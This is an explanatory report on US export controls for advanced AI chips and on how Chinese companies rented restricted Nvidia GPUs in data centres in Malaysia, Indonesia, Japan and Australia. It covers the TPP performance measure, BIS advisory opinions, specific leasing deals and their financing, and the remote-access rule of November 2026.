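# Renting restricted AI chips through data centres in third countries

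## What does it mean to rent a restricted chip from abroad?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time its stated policy was to refuse. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still pay a data centre in another country for time on them and use them over the internet. US law generally allowed such rentals until 19 November 2026, when a new rule made large ones subject to a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the rule.

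Suppose that in 2024 a company in Shenzhen wants a server with eight H100 chips, which the American company Nvidia designed for data centres. Nobody may sell it that server without a US licence, and BIS would almost certainly reject the application. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner may buy the same server without a licence. It buys one, installs it in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and charges the Shenzhen company by the hour to use it. Engineers in Shenzhen log in, copy their program and data to the server, run the program for some weeks and copy back the result. The chips stay in Johor, and the Malaysian company owns them throughout.

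### What the customer pays for

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a kind of chip that engineers first developed to draw images on a screen and that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer turns the user's request into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, until it produces an answer. During training, the computer searches for good weights by running the model on an example, measuring how far the output missed, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, which a GPU can do for many pairs at once. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers split the training among thousands of chips, which have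 to exchange intermediate results constantly. The speed of the connections between chips therefore matters as well as the speed of the chips themselves.

The service the Shenzhen company bought in Johor is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it. The cloud operator, the company that runs the computers and sells their use over a network, owns the server and keeps it powered and cool. The customer decides what the server computes and can use it to train its own model. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, says the industry calls this service "GPUaaS" when it consists of AI chips, and attributes the growth of that business to the freedom US export law allowed it.

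Data centres also rent out space, an arrangement called colocation. The customer brings its own server and pays for floor space, electricity and cooling. Because the customer owns the chips, it must first buy them from someone. A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by putting the server in Johor, because the requirement applies to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent even when they operate in other countries.

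A customer can also pay for answers from a finished model. It sends questions to the model's developer, usually through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another, and gets back text, images or code. The customer never controls the chip and cannot load its own program onto it. US regulators have treated this as a separate service from IaaS. In January 2025, BIS added conditions for approved data centres to its regulations. They named API access to models alongside IaaS for running models, and permitted both. Neither phrase covers IaaS for training, the use that most worried US officials. BIS has since rescinded the conditions, though CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations, still carried them in August 2026.

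### The terms of US export law

The relevant regulations are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Their basic terms describe things that move or change hands. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export first as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* explains that a reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country. If a distributor sends the server from California to Johor, that is an export. If the Malaysian company later trucks it to Singapore, that is a reexport, and if it sells the server to a neighbour in Johor, that is an in-country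 transfer.

The word "transmission" is included because software and technical knowledge can leave a country electronically. Remote work can therefore count as an export. Freshfields warns that access to controlled technology, such as design information, can be an export to the country of the person who reads it. A customer who uses a chip to run calculations on its own data normally receives no such technology.

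An item of US origin stays under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) however many times its owners resell it, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over a server in Johor for as long as the server exists. The EAR also cover a foreign-made product if it contains more than a set share of controlled US parts, or if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software and is going to specified destinations. The second test matters a great deal here because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

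A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and most goods need none. To find out whether one is needed, a seller checks the item's classification, then its destination, then who will use it and for what. An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on the intended use, whatever the destination. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application, and under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect refusal.

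Every chip rule also refers to Country Group D:5 and to advanced computing items. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. Macau is not on the list, and BIS names it separately each time. Advanced computing items are the AI chips, and the servers containing them, that the EAR control based on performance. The chips are classified as 3A090 and the computers built around them as 4A090.

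### How the rules measure a chip

To control chips by performance, BIS needs a number that works for any manufacturer's design. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined, in a rule of October 2023, as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip could in theory carry out in a second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts one such step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies.

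Nvidia's figure for the H100 is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Manufacturers' figures already count each step twice, so this corresponds to about 989.5 MacTOPS, and

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The quicker way is to multiply the advertised figure by the bit length, 1,979 × 8. Doubling the advertised figure first gives twice the correct result. Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. BIS counts only the dense figure, for calculations in which the chip skips nothing.

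Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. TPP is still a rough measure, because it is a theoretical peak that real programs do not reach, and it leaves out the chip's memory and its connections to other chips, both of which affect how fast a large model trains or runs.

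Exporters applying for a licence must also add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to the EAR's application instructions, as copied at CustomsMobile. The eight H100s in the Johor server total about 127,000. Totals like this later gave BIS a way to decide how much rented computing is too much.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first chip controls. They applied to China and covered a chip only if it had both a score of 4,800 or more on a forerunner of TPP and a data transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS would presume denial for most licence applications. A manufacturer could escape the control by slowing a chip's connections while keeping its full computing power, and in October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate test. From 17 November, the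 main category covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. A second category covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, leaving out those it counts among its closer partners. It would presume approval for most of the newly covered destinations. It would presume denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, and for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is in one of them.

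The company in Johor needed no licence in 2024 because Malaysia was not on the 2023 list. Since then, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has moved the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for China. In November 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempted recipients with a US headquarters or parent.

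### Arbitrage and smuggling

Regulatory arbitrage means taking lawful advantage of a difference between two sets of rules, as when a shipowner registers a vessel in the country with the lowest fees. The Shenzhen company used two such differences. First, the server could go to Malaysia without a licence but needed one to go to China. Second, the EAR governed handing over a chip but mostly did not govern using it over a network, a position that BIS had set out for cloud operators in advisory opinions from 2009 onwards.

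The gap in the controls came more from the difference between renting a chip and exporting it than from where the chip was. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a briefing on a bill in Congress, notes that the controls generally did not stop customers in China from accessing restricted GPUs inside the United States either. Foreign data centres were therefore only one place to rent, and the gap would have existed even if every restricted chip had stayed in the United States.

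Unlike arbitrage, which stays within the rules, smuggling sends the chip itself to a forbidden place or a forbidden owner. If the Malaysian company ships the server to Shenzhen without a licence, it has made an unlawful reexport. It also breaks the law if it leaves the server where it is but sells it to the Shenzhen company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, because this is an in-country transfer to a buyer with a Chinese parent. The same engineers may log in to the server the next morning. The usual export-control term for both offences is diversion. They differ from the rental in who owns the chip or where it is, though the computing that reaches Shenzhen can be identical in all three cases.

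Renting reveals a gap between the aims BIS announced and its licence requirement. In 2022 BIS wrote of "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", and listed weapons design, intelligence and surveillance among the uses that concerned it. But the licence requirement in the same document applied to exports, reexports and transfers of chips, and a tenant gets access to advanced computing without any of these. A tenant does get less than an owner, because the operator can cut the tenant off and the tenant can't move a rented chip from its rack in Johor to a military laboratory. The difference is smaller for training a model, because the tenant can copy the finished weights home and keep them after the lease ends.

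Critics call such rentals a "cloud loophole", and *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for BIS's November rule, describes remote computing in third countries as a way to circumvent existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) Circumvention in this sense need not be illegal, but whether every past rental was lawful is a separate question, and Morrison Foerster describe some of BIS's recent assertions about it as significant but contestable.

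Smuggling and lawful rental call for different remedies. A government with enough inspectors and evidence can pursue smugglers under existing law, but it has to change the rules to stop lawful rentals. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), deals with the two problems in separate provisions. One covers data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and another covers five countries where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion.

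An outsider may struggle to tell whether a firm is renting a chip from an independent company or from one it owns. If a company in Johor belongs, through a chain of holding companies, to the Shenzhen firm renting its server, then the server needed a licence on the day it arrived, and the firm is paying the hourly bills to its own subsidiary.

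## How does a data centre abroad serve a customer in China?

In the Johor example, one Malaysian company bought, housed and rented out the server. In the deals that reporters have traced, several companies share that work, and the tenant in China often signs before anyone has bought the chips. In one deal, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, arranged to rent about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced the route of those chips in November 2025.

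### From Nvidia to the tenant

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley company that builds servers around them. Aivres supplied them in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 connected Blackwell chips. According to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* (2025), which retells the Journal's investigation, Aivres sold 32 racks in mid-2024 to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. That makes 2,304 chips. Another retelling, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, puts the price at about $100 million.

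Indosat bought the racks after Aivres had found it a customer, the start-up INF Tech, which had signed a contract to use them. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder Qi Yuan heads the AI institute, reportedly attended the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. Aivres had a reason to find the customer, since a telecoms company that already has one will buy racks it might not otherwise risk buying.

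Aivres bought chips from Nvidia, Indosat bought racks from Aivres, and INF Tech bought computing time from Indosat. INF Tech had no contract with Nvidia for these chips and never owned any of them.

Many deals need a fourth contract because the company that owns the servers does not own the building. Indosat put the racks in its own site in Jakarta. By contrast, Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) describes letters of intent under which Aolani, a cloud operator founded in Singapore, would take space, measured by the electricity available, at several sites in Malaysia and install and run the GPUs there once the buildings are complete. In this arrangement, called colocation, the cloud operator is the landlord's customer, and the landlord may have no dealings with the company whose programs run on the machines.

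The Chinese company Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. The US government put Inspur on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on supercomputers for the Chinese military. Aivres is an American company, so it could still buy from Nvidia. Indosat could buy from Aivres because the sale to Indonesia did not then need a licence. Lawyers told the Journal that the lease was also legal, as long as INF Tech was not involved in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

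All three companies defended the deal. Nvidia said its compliance staff had vetted and cleared its partners before they received any shipment. INF Tech said it did no military research and followed US export rules. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers had to follow the same regulations, and that INF Tech would never have physical access to the chips.

The racks reached Jakarta in 2025, more than a year after the reported date of the sale. Tom's Hardware reported that they were in place by October, while Fudzilla wrote in mid-November that work would start once installation was complete. INF Tech planned to use them for financial modelling and scientific work such as drug discovery.

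### How a tenant's contract pays for the chips

The owner of the servers buys them from a server maker, which pays Nvidia for the chips. The owner has to pay upfront but collects the tenant's rent over the following years, so the owner, its investors or a bank must advance the money.

Lending for AI chips is risky for a bank because the chips lose value as Nvidia releases faster ones, which makes them poor security for a long loan, and because the borrower may be a small company with no other income. A long contract with a large tenant removes much of the second risk. If the tenant has promised to pay for three years whether or not it uses the chips, the bank is in effect relying on the tenant's credit. A contract that the tenant could end after a month would give the bank almost no protection.

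The Japanese company Datasection moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure only in 2024 (Benzinga, 2025). In July 2025 it agreed to buy 5,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a Blackwell model, for a site near Osaka. According to an account of a Financial Times investigation on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the chips cost $272 million, and the purchase was backed by a three-year, $406 million contract with "one of the world's largest cloud firms".

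If the customer pays in equal instalments, Datasection receives about $135 million a year. After two years it has collected $271 million, almost exactly the price of the chips. Electricity, staff, rent and interest push the break-even point back. If they came to $30 million a year, Datasection would recover its outlay after

272 ÷ (135 − 30) ≈ 2.6 years,

just inside the term of the contract, and it would still own 5,000 used chips at the end. Had the customer been free to leave after one year, Datasection would have risked being about $167 million short at that point.

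The same figures imply a rent of roughly $3.10 per chip per hour. Three years have 26,280 hours, so 5,000 chips provide about 131 million chip-hours for $406 million. About $2.10 of the hourly rent pays for the chip. The actual rate is higher if the contract covers only some of the 5,000 chips.

Datasection soon agreed a larger deal, for a second cluster in Sydney. This contract was also for three years, and was worth $800 million. The first 10,000 chips, of the newer B300 model, were to cost $521 million. If the contract covers only those chips, the rent again comes to a little over $3 per chip per hour. Digitimes reported that the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec was working with Datasection to secure the servers.

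In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the arrangement, identified the customer as Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat. As quoted by Wccftech, it reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for a significant portion of its 15,000 Blackwell chips, and that the customer dealt with it through a third party. These figures match the two contracts, which total $1,206 million and 15,000 chips. Asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable. Nvidia said the export rules by design allow companies to build such clouds.

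The third party makes it harder to tell whose promise to pay supported the purchase. If a middleman signed the contract, Datasection and its lenders depend first on the middleman's ability to pay, and on Tencent's only if Tencent guaranteed the payments or signed a matching contract.

### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

On 12 March 2026, Reuters reported a much larger plan, citing the Wall Street Journal. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, was working with Aolani to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 chips in total. Tom's Hardware identified the systems as the same type of 72-chip rack that Indosat had bought, which is consistent with the reported total (500 × 72 = 36,000). Aivres was again the supplier, and Aolani would own and operate the cluster.

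The hardware was likely to cost more than $2.5 billion, and Aolani told the Journal that it currently ran about $100 million worth. Companies do not usually pay for a twenty-five-fold expansion of their equipment from their own earnings. A long contract with ByteDance would be the obvious security for a loan, but the reports did not identify who was paying. If a Chinese company had supplied the money on terms that gave it control of the servers, a regulator could question whether that company was really renting them.

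ByteDance intended to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world. It was also considering more than 7,000 B200 chips at a data centre in Indonesia. Nvidia said it had no objection, provided the builders of the cluster complied with US export controls. The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) gave what the hardware would cost "if the plan goes through", so the 36,000 chips were a target and should not be counted as in use.

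By October, Aolani had letters of intent for up to 500 megawatts of new capacity in Malaysia, due to begin operating in the second half of 2027, on top of about 80 megawatts it had committed to in 2026. A 72-chip Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so ByteDance's 500 racks would need about 60 megawatts before cooling. The 80 megawatts would therefore be about the right size for them, though Aolani said only that its expansion would serve large global cloud companies, AI companies and local demand.

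| Owner and site | Reported tenant | Chips | Reported hardware cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, Jakarta | INF Tech | 2,304 | about $100 million | about $43,000 |
| Datasection, Osaka | Tencent | 5,000 | $272 million | about $54,000 |
| Datasection, Sydney (first batch) | Tencent | 10,000 | $521 million | about $52,000 |
| Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | ByteDance | about 36,000 | more than $2.5 billion | about $69,000 |

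The figures in the last column come from simple division and are only loosely comparable. Datasection's figures are for purchases it had agreed, while Aolani's is an outside estimate for the whole build-out, which may include storage and networks. The Indosat figure looks low for racks that also contain ordinary processors and a lot of wiring. It is a round number from people close to the deal, and the true price may have been higher.

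### Other ways to rent

Each of these clusters had one main customer lined up in advance. A company that needs fewer chips, or needs them only for a few weeks, can rent from a large American cloud company. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* reports that Chinese AI firms have rented Nvidia servers from Google and Microsoft, among others. The cloud company has already bought the machines and shares them among many customers, so it doesn't need a commitment from any one of them to finance the purchase. It bears the risk of idle machines and charges more per hour to customers who make no commitment. A customer without a commitment can't count on getting thousands of closely connected chips at short notice, and it depends on an American company that can close its account. It can also rent in the United States instead of a third country, since the same cloud companies have data centres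 there.

Chinese cloud companies also have data centres abroad. Tencent's cloud business launched its first Malaysian "region", a group of data centres offered to customers as one location, according to Webull's *Tencent Holdings (SEHK:700) Gains Access To Advanced AI Chips In China* (August 2026). RCR Wireless' *AI Infra Insights* reports a new Tencent zone in Osaka, its third in Japan. Renting from a Chinese company's data centre abroad is the most convenient arrangement for a Chinese customer, because the customer can keep the supplier, the software and often the contract it has at home. But Tencent needs a US licence to buy restricted chips for a region it owns. Without one, it has to use less powerful chips there or rent restricted ones from another company. The Datasection deal would have given Tencent restricted chips in the same part of Japan as its own zone. It is unclear whether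 Tencent offers them to the zone's customers.

Some intermediaries bring together money, chips and tenants but do little cloud business themselves. Quartz describes Derek Aw, a former Bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in the United States and Dubai to help pay for servers with H100 chips. Aw's company placed more than 300 of the servers in an Australian data centre, where a company in Beijing used them. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a similar scheme in Malaysia. A fund manager there secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease to them. One investor, Adam Ooi, put in $5 million in January 2025 after hearing that returns were promised and that it was best to invest before the rules tightened.

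A lease can also change hands. Huang and Lin report that a Beijing technology firm rented 200 servers in Malaysia that the data centre had originally set aside for an American cloud company. Such cases reassure lenders because they suggest that an owner who loses one tenant can find another. They also show how little one can learn about the user from the hardware. The servers stayed the same when the tenant changed, so Nvidia would have had no reason to notice unless someone told it.

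With every intermediary, the companies at either end of the chain know less about each other. Nvidia knows the server maker and may vet the buyer. The buyer knows the company that signed the lease, which may be a reseller or a subsidiary of the actual user. Huang and Lin conclude that the intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone has broken a US rule.

### Moving the data out and the model back

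A tenant that wants to train a model has to get its training data to the chips. The internet is good enough for small jobs but may not be for large ones, as the most widely reported case shows.

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase containing 15 hard drives. Their employer, an AI developer that Huang and Lin do not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. If each server held eight chips, as is common, that was about 2,400 chips, roughly as many as INF Tech's. Going by the Journal's wording, the drives together held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips, or about 1.3 terabytes each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* instead counts 80 terabytes per drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes.

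The engineers flew because they reckoned that sending the data over the internet could take months. A terabyte is a trillion bytes and a byte is eight bits, so 80 terabytes come to 640 trillion bits. A connection that steadily carries 100 million bits per second needs

640 trillion ÷ 100 million = 6.4 million seconds,

or 74 days. A connection ten times as fast would take a little over a week, so the case for the suitcase depends on what kind of international line a company can get.

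Before the flight, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected that major changes would be difficult once the data had left the country. The company had already used the same data centre in July 2024, renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the company to rent through a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur.

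The engineers took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. The results were much smaller than the training data because the number of weights is fixed in advance. A model with 200 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 400 gigabytes however much data it was trained on. Those weights would arrive in about nine hours on the same slow line that would need 74 days for the training data.

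Malaysia's government said in June 2025 that it was verifying the reports, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story in Fortune. By then the engineers had already taken their model home, and Malaysia could no longer have recovered it.

Distance hardly slows the training itself, because the heavy traffic between the chips runs over cables inside the building. Once the data has arrived, the link to China carries little more than commands, progress reports and, at the end, the model's weights. An engineer in Beijing might wait a tenth of a second for a response to a command, but that delay doesn't matter in a job that runs for weeks. If an undersea cable fails, the chips can keep training and the engineer can look at the results when the connection returns.

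When a finished model serves the public from abroad, every request and its answer have to travel the distance. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, and Johor is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. Real cables take detours and the equipment along them adds delays, which might bring the total to 50 milliseconds or more. This is barely noticeable with a chatbot that takes several seconds to write a reply. It matters more for a service that has to respond almost immediately, such as a voice assistant or a system that picks the next video while the user scrolls. The delay also adds up when a program calls a model many times in a row and needs each answer before making the next call. Two hundred such calls at 50 milliseconds each add ten seconds of waiting.

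A Chinese company therefore has good technical reasons to use chips abroad for training and for customers near the data centre, and chips at home for users in China. ByteDance says it plans to use the Aolani cluster in Malaysia for research and to meet demand from customers worldwide, which fits this pattern.

### The deals since November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 first affected these arrangements through their financing. The day before, *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that banks had stopped work on a loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance was to use remotely. The same day, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Citi and JPMorgan had written US chip export terms into a loan for Bridge Data Centres, which once supplied Megaspeed, the Singapore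 cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion.

A week later Bloomberg counted four loans, worth a total of $7.8 billion, that faced delays, further reviews or a lack of lenders. The projects served ByteDance, Tencent and the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) adds that no deal had been reported as cancelled.

A tenant's contract is good security for a bank loan only if the data centre's owner can get the chips, since a tenant will not pay rent for an empty hall. Before November, an owner in Malaysia with a signed tenant and a loan could be fairly confident of delivery. Now the owner may have both and still be refused the licence. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reports that banks are weighing this risk. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia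 AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want to see the licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips.

Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro passed the message on to their customers. The halt may last only until Nvidia and its partners have worked out how to comply with the new licence requirement.

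Aolani has the most to lose of the operators in these cases, because it had yet to install most of the chips in its plan when the Journal described it. It is unclear how many of ByteDance's 36,000 chips had reached Malaysia by 19 November. Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The projects that count on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk.

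Indosat's 32 racks were in Jakarta long before Nvidia stopped its shipments, though it is not clear whether INF Tech still rents them. The halt covers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where INF Tech had hoped to expand with local operators. In August 2026 Indosat's Qatari affiliate, Ooredoo, presented Zankore, a computing venture with Nvidia and the network company Nokia aimed at Southeast Asia. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that the project grew out of Indosat's partnership with Nvidia.

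Datasection's clusters are in Japan and Australia, where neither Nvidia's halt nor the new licence requirement for five countries applies. But BIS's separate provision on data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies applies worldwide, so Datasection's lenders still have to consider it. By August 2026, Tencent had received approval for limited shipments into China of H200 chips, which it can own but which are weaker than the B300s in Sydney.

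## Why was renting lawful when buying was not, and where did the law draw the line?

The tenants in these deals depended on a letter that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2009, nearly fourteen years before it first restricted AI chips. A cloud company had asked whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to its business. BIS replied that selling computing power was a service and that the EAR did not cover it. Cloud operators still faced some limits after that answer. In 2023 BIS added a licence requirement that made it very hard for Chinese companies to own restricted chips abroad, but they could still rent them.

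### The advisory opinions

An advisory opinion is BIS's written answer to a company's question about its own circumstances. This one (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) concerned a provider whose customers stored data or ran programs on its machines over the internet. BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover the service because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In the Johor example, the server stays in the data centre, and the Shenzhen company receives only the results its own program computes from its own data.

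The answer covered only the computing. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or manuals and advice that are not public, that counts as an ordinary export. BIS looked separately at the results that a customer downloads. It reasoned that a customer abroad gets the main benefit when results leave the United States, but cannot be the exporter, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. The provider is not the exporter either unless it acts as the customer's agent, so a foreign customer could download results from an American server without anyone counting as the exporter.

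Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. As Latham & Watkins explain, BIS concluded in 2011 that a cloud company needs no export licence for foreign IT workers who can see its customers' controlled data, again because the company is not the exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the opinions put the burden of compliance on the cloud's user, not the provider.

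BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to customers who use a program on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS wrote that the foreign user "sends its data to the cloud for processing" and receives the processed data, so "there is no export of software". It acknowledged that some technology might still cross the border.

### Testing the argument

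Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, a commentary on the 2014 opinion, calls this a "literalist view" of exports, since someone abroad who runs Photoshop on an American server can do everything that a copy on their own computer would allow. The objection is at least as strong for AI chips, because a company buys an H100 for the calculations the chip performs, and a company that rents one gets the same calculations.

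A literal reading is at least workable. If using a machine from a distance counted as exporting it, every foreigner who opened a web page on a controlled server would be receiving an export. To avoid that result, BIS would have needed a test to separate trivial uses from important ones, such as a minimum amount of computing, and the opinions contain no such test.

The facts of the two cases match less well. The provider in 2009 said that it could not see what its customers were running and that its system spread their work over whatever machines were free, whereas Indosat bought 32 racks with a particular tenant in mind. BIS had warned that any departure from the facts in the letter might change the legal result. But BIS's main reason does not depend on customers sharing machines, since a tenant with a whole cluster to itself still receives no chip.

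Critics have a stronger argument under the definition of an in-country transfer, because an item can change its end user without moving. If an operator reserves thousands of chips for one company for three years, a regulator could argue that the company has become their end user. BIS did not discuss in-country transfers in 2009. The regulator would also have to explain why an ordinary short rental is not a transfer. Length and exclusivity would presumably matter, but the definition mentions neither. BIS's statements of November 2026 about past deployments have given the dispute practical importance.

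Some members of Congress thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access. Latham & Watkins quote Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely. The statute BIS acts under covers exports, reexports, in-country transfers and certain activities of US persons.

BIS could, however, indirectly control remote use, as the 2009 letter explains. A standing permission called License Exception APP let exporters ship certain computers without individual licences, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either physically or over a network. BIS confirmed that this condition still applied to the computer even if its owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR. BIS waived the condition for clouds in which nobody could tell which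 customer was using which machine.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same method in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell the Nvidia H200 to China. Applicants had to list remote users who were in China, Russia, Iran or several other places, or whose ultimate parent companies were there. The buyer also had to check its customers and prevent unauthorised ones from using the chips. But BIS can attach such conditions only to chips whose export it controls. In 2024 the Malaysian company in Johor needed no licence for its H100s, so there was no application to which BIS could attach conditions about tenants.

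### Weapons, US persons and the Entity List

BIS had attached a serious qualification to its first opinion, telling the cloud company that renting out computers was still subject to section 744.6 of the EAR. That section restricts what a US person may do, and it can apply to services and goods that the EAR do not otherwise restrict. A US person is, roughly, an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. In 2009 such a person needed a licence to provide any service that they knew would directly assist missile work in or by listed countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

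Whether the rental is lawful then depends on what the provider knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. An American cloud company that rents servers to a missile designer therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody told it outright. But BIS said in 2009 that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. A provider that asked few questions would learn little, and an ordinary commercial customer would give it no reason to suspect weapons work.

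The restriction also depends on whether a US person provides the service. A Malaysian operator with Malaysian staff is not a US person, but an American engineer it employs is, and so is an American company that manages its servers.

Other end-use controls apply to anyone who supplies chips, American or not. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a controlled chip will be used for weapons of mass destruction or by a foreign military intelligence service. These controls were the reason for the caveat that lawyers gave the Wall Street Journal about INF Tech's lease in Jakarta.

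The Entity List names organisations that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the agency has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Suppliers need a licence to send these organisations items that they could otherwise have sent freely. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that violations of the list accounted for six of the seven export enforcement actions in the year to that point.

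The list restricts the supply of items. By the reasoning of 2009, a listed Chinese company that rents time on a server in Malaysia receives no item, so the rental needs no licence. A supplier that ships chips to the operator specifically for that tenant faces more legal risk, because BIS could treat the tenant as the chips' real end user.

### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS explained how the end-use controls might apply to AI. *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) names three activities that may need a licence when they involve training a model for a company with headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China:

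- supplying advanced chips to a party such as a foreign data centre that will do the training;
- changing the end use or end user of chips that a data centre already has, so that someone can use them for the training;
- providing support or services for the training, if the provider is a US person.

In every case the person must also know that somebody will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That condition excludes most commercial training. A supplier might well know that a Shanghai company intends to train a financial model in Jakarta, but it is much less likely to know that an intelligence agency will use the result. The statement also refers only to training and does not mention running a finished model.

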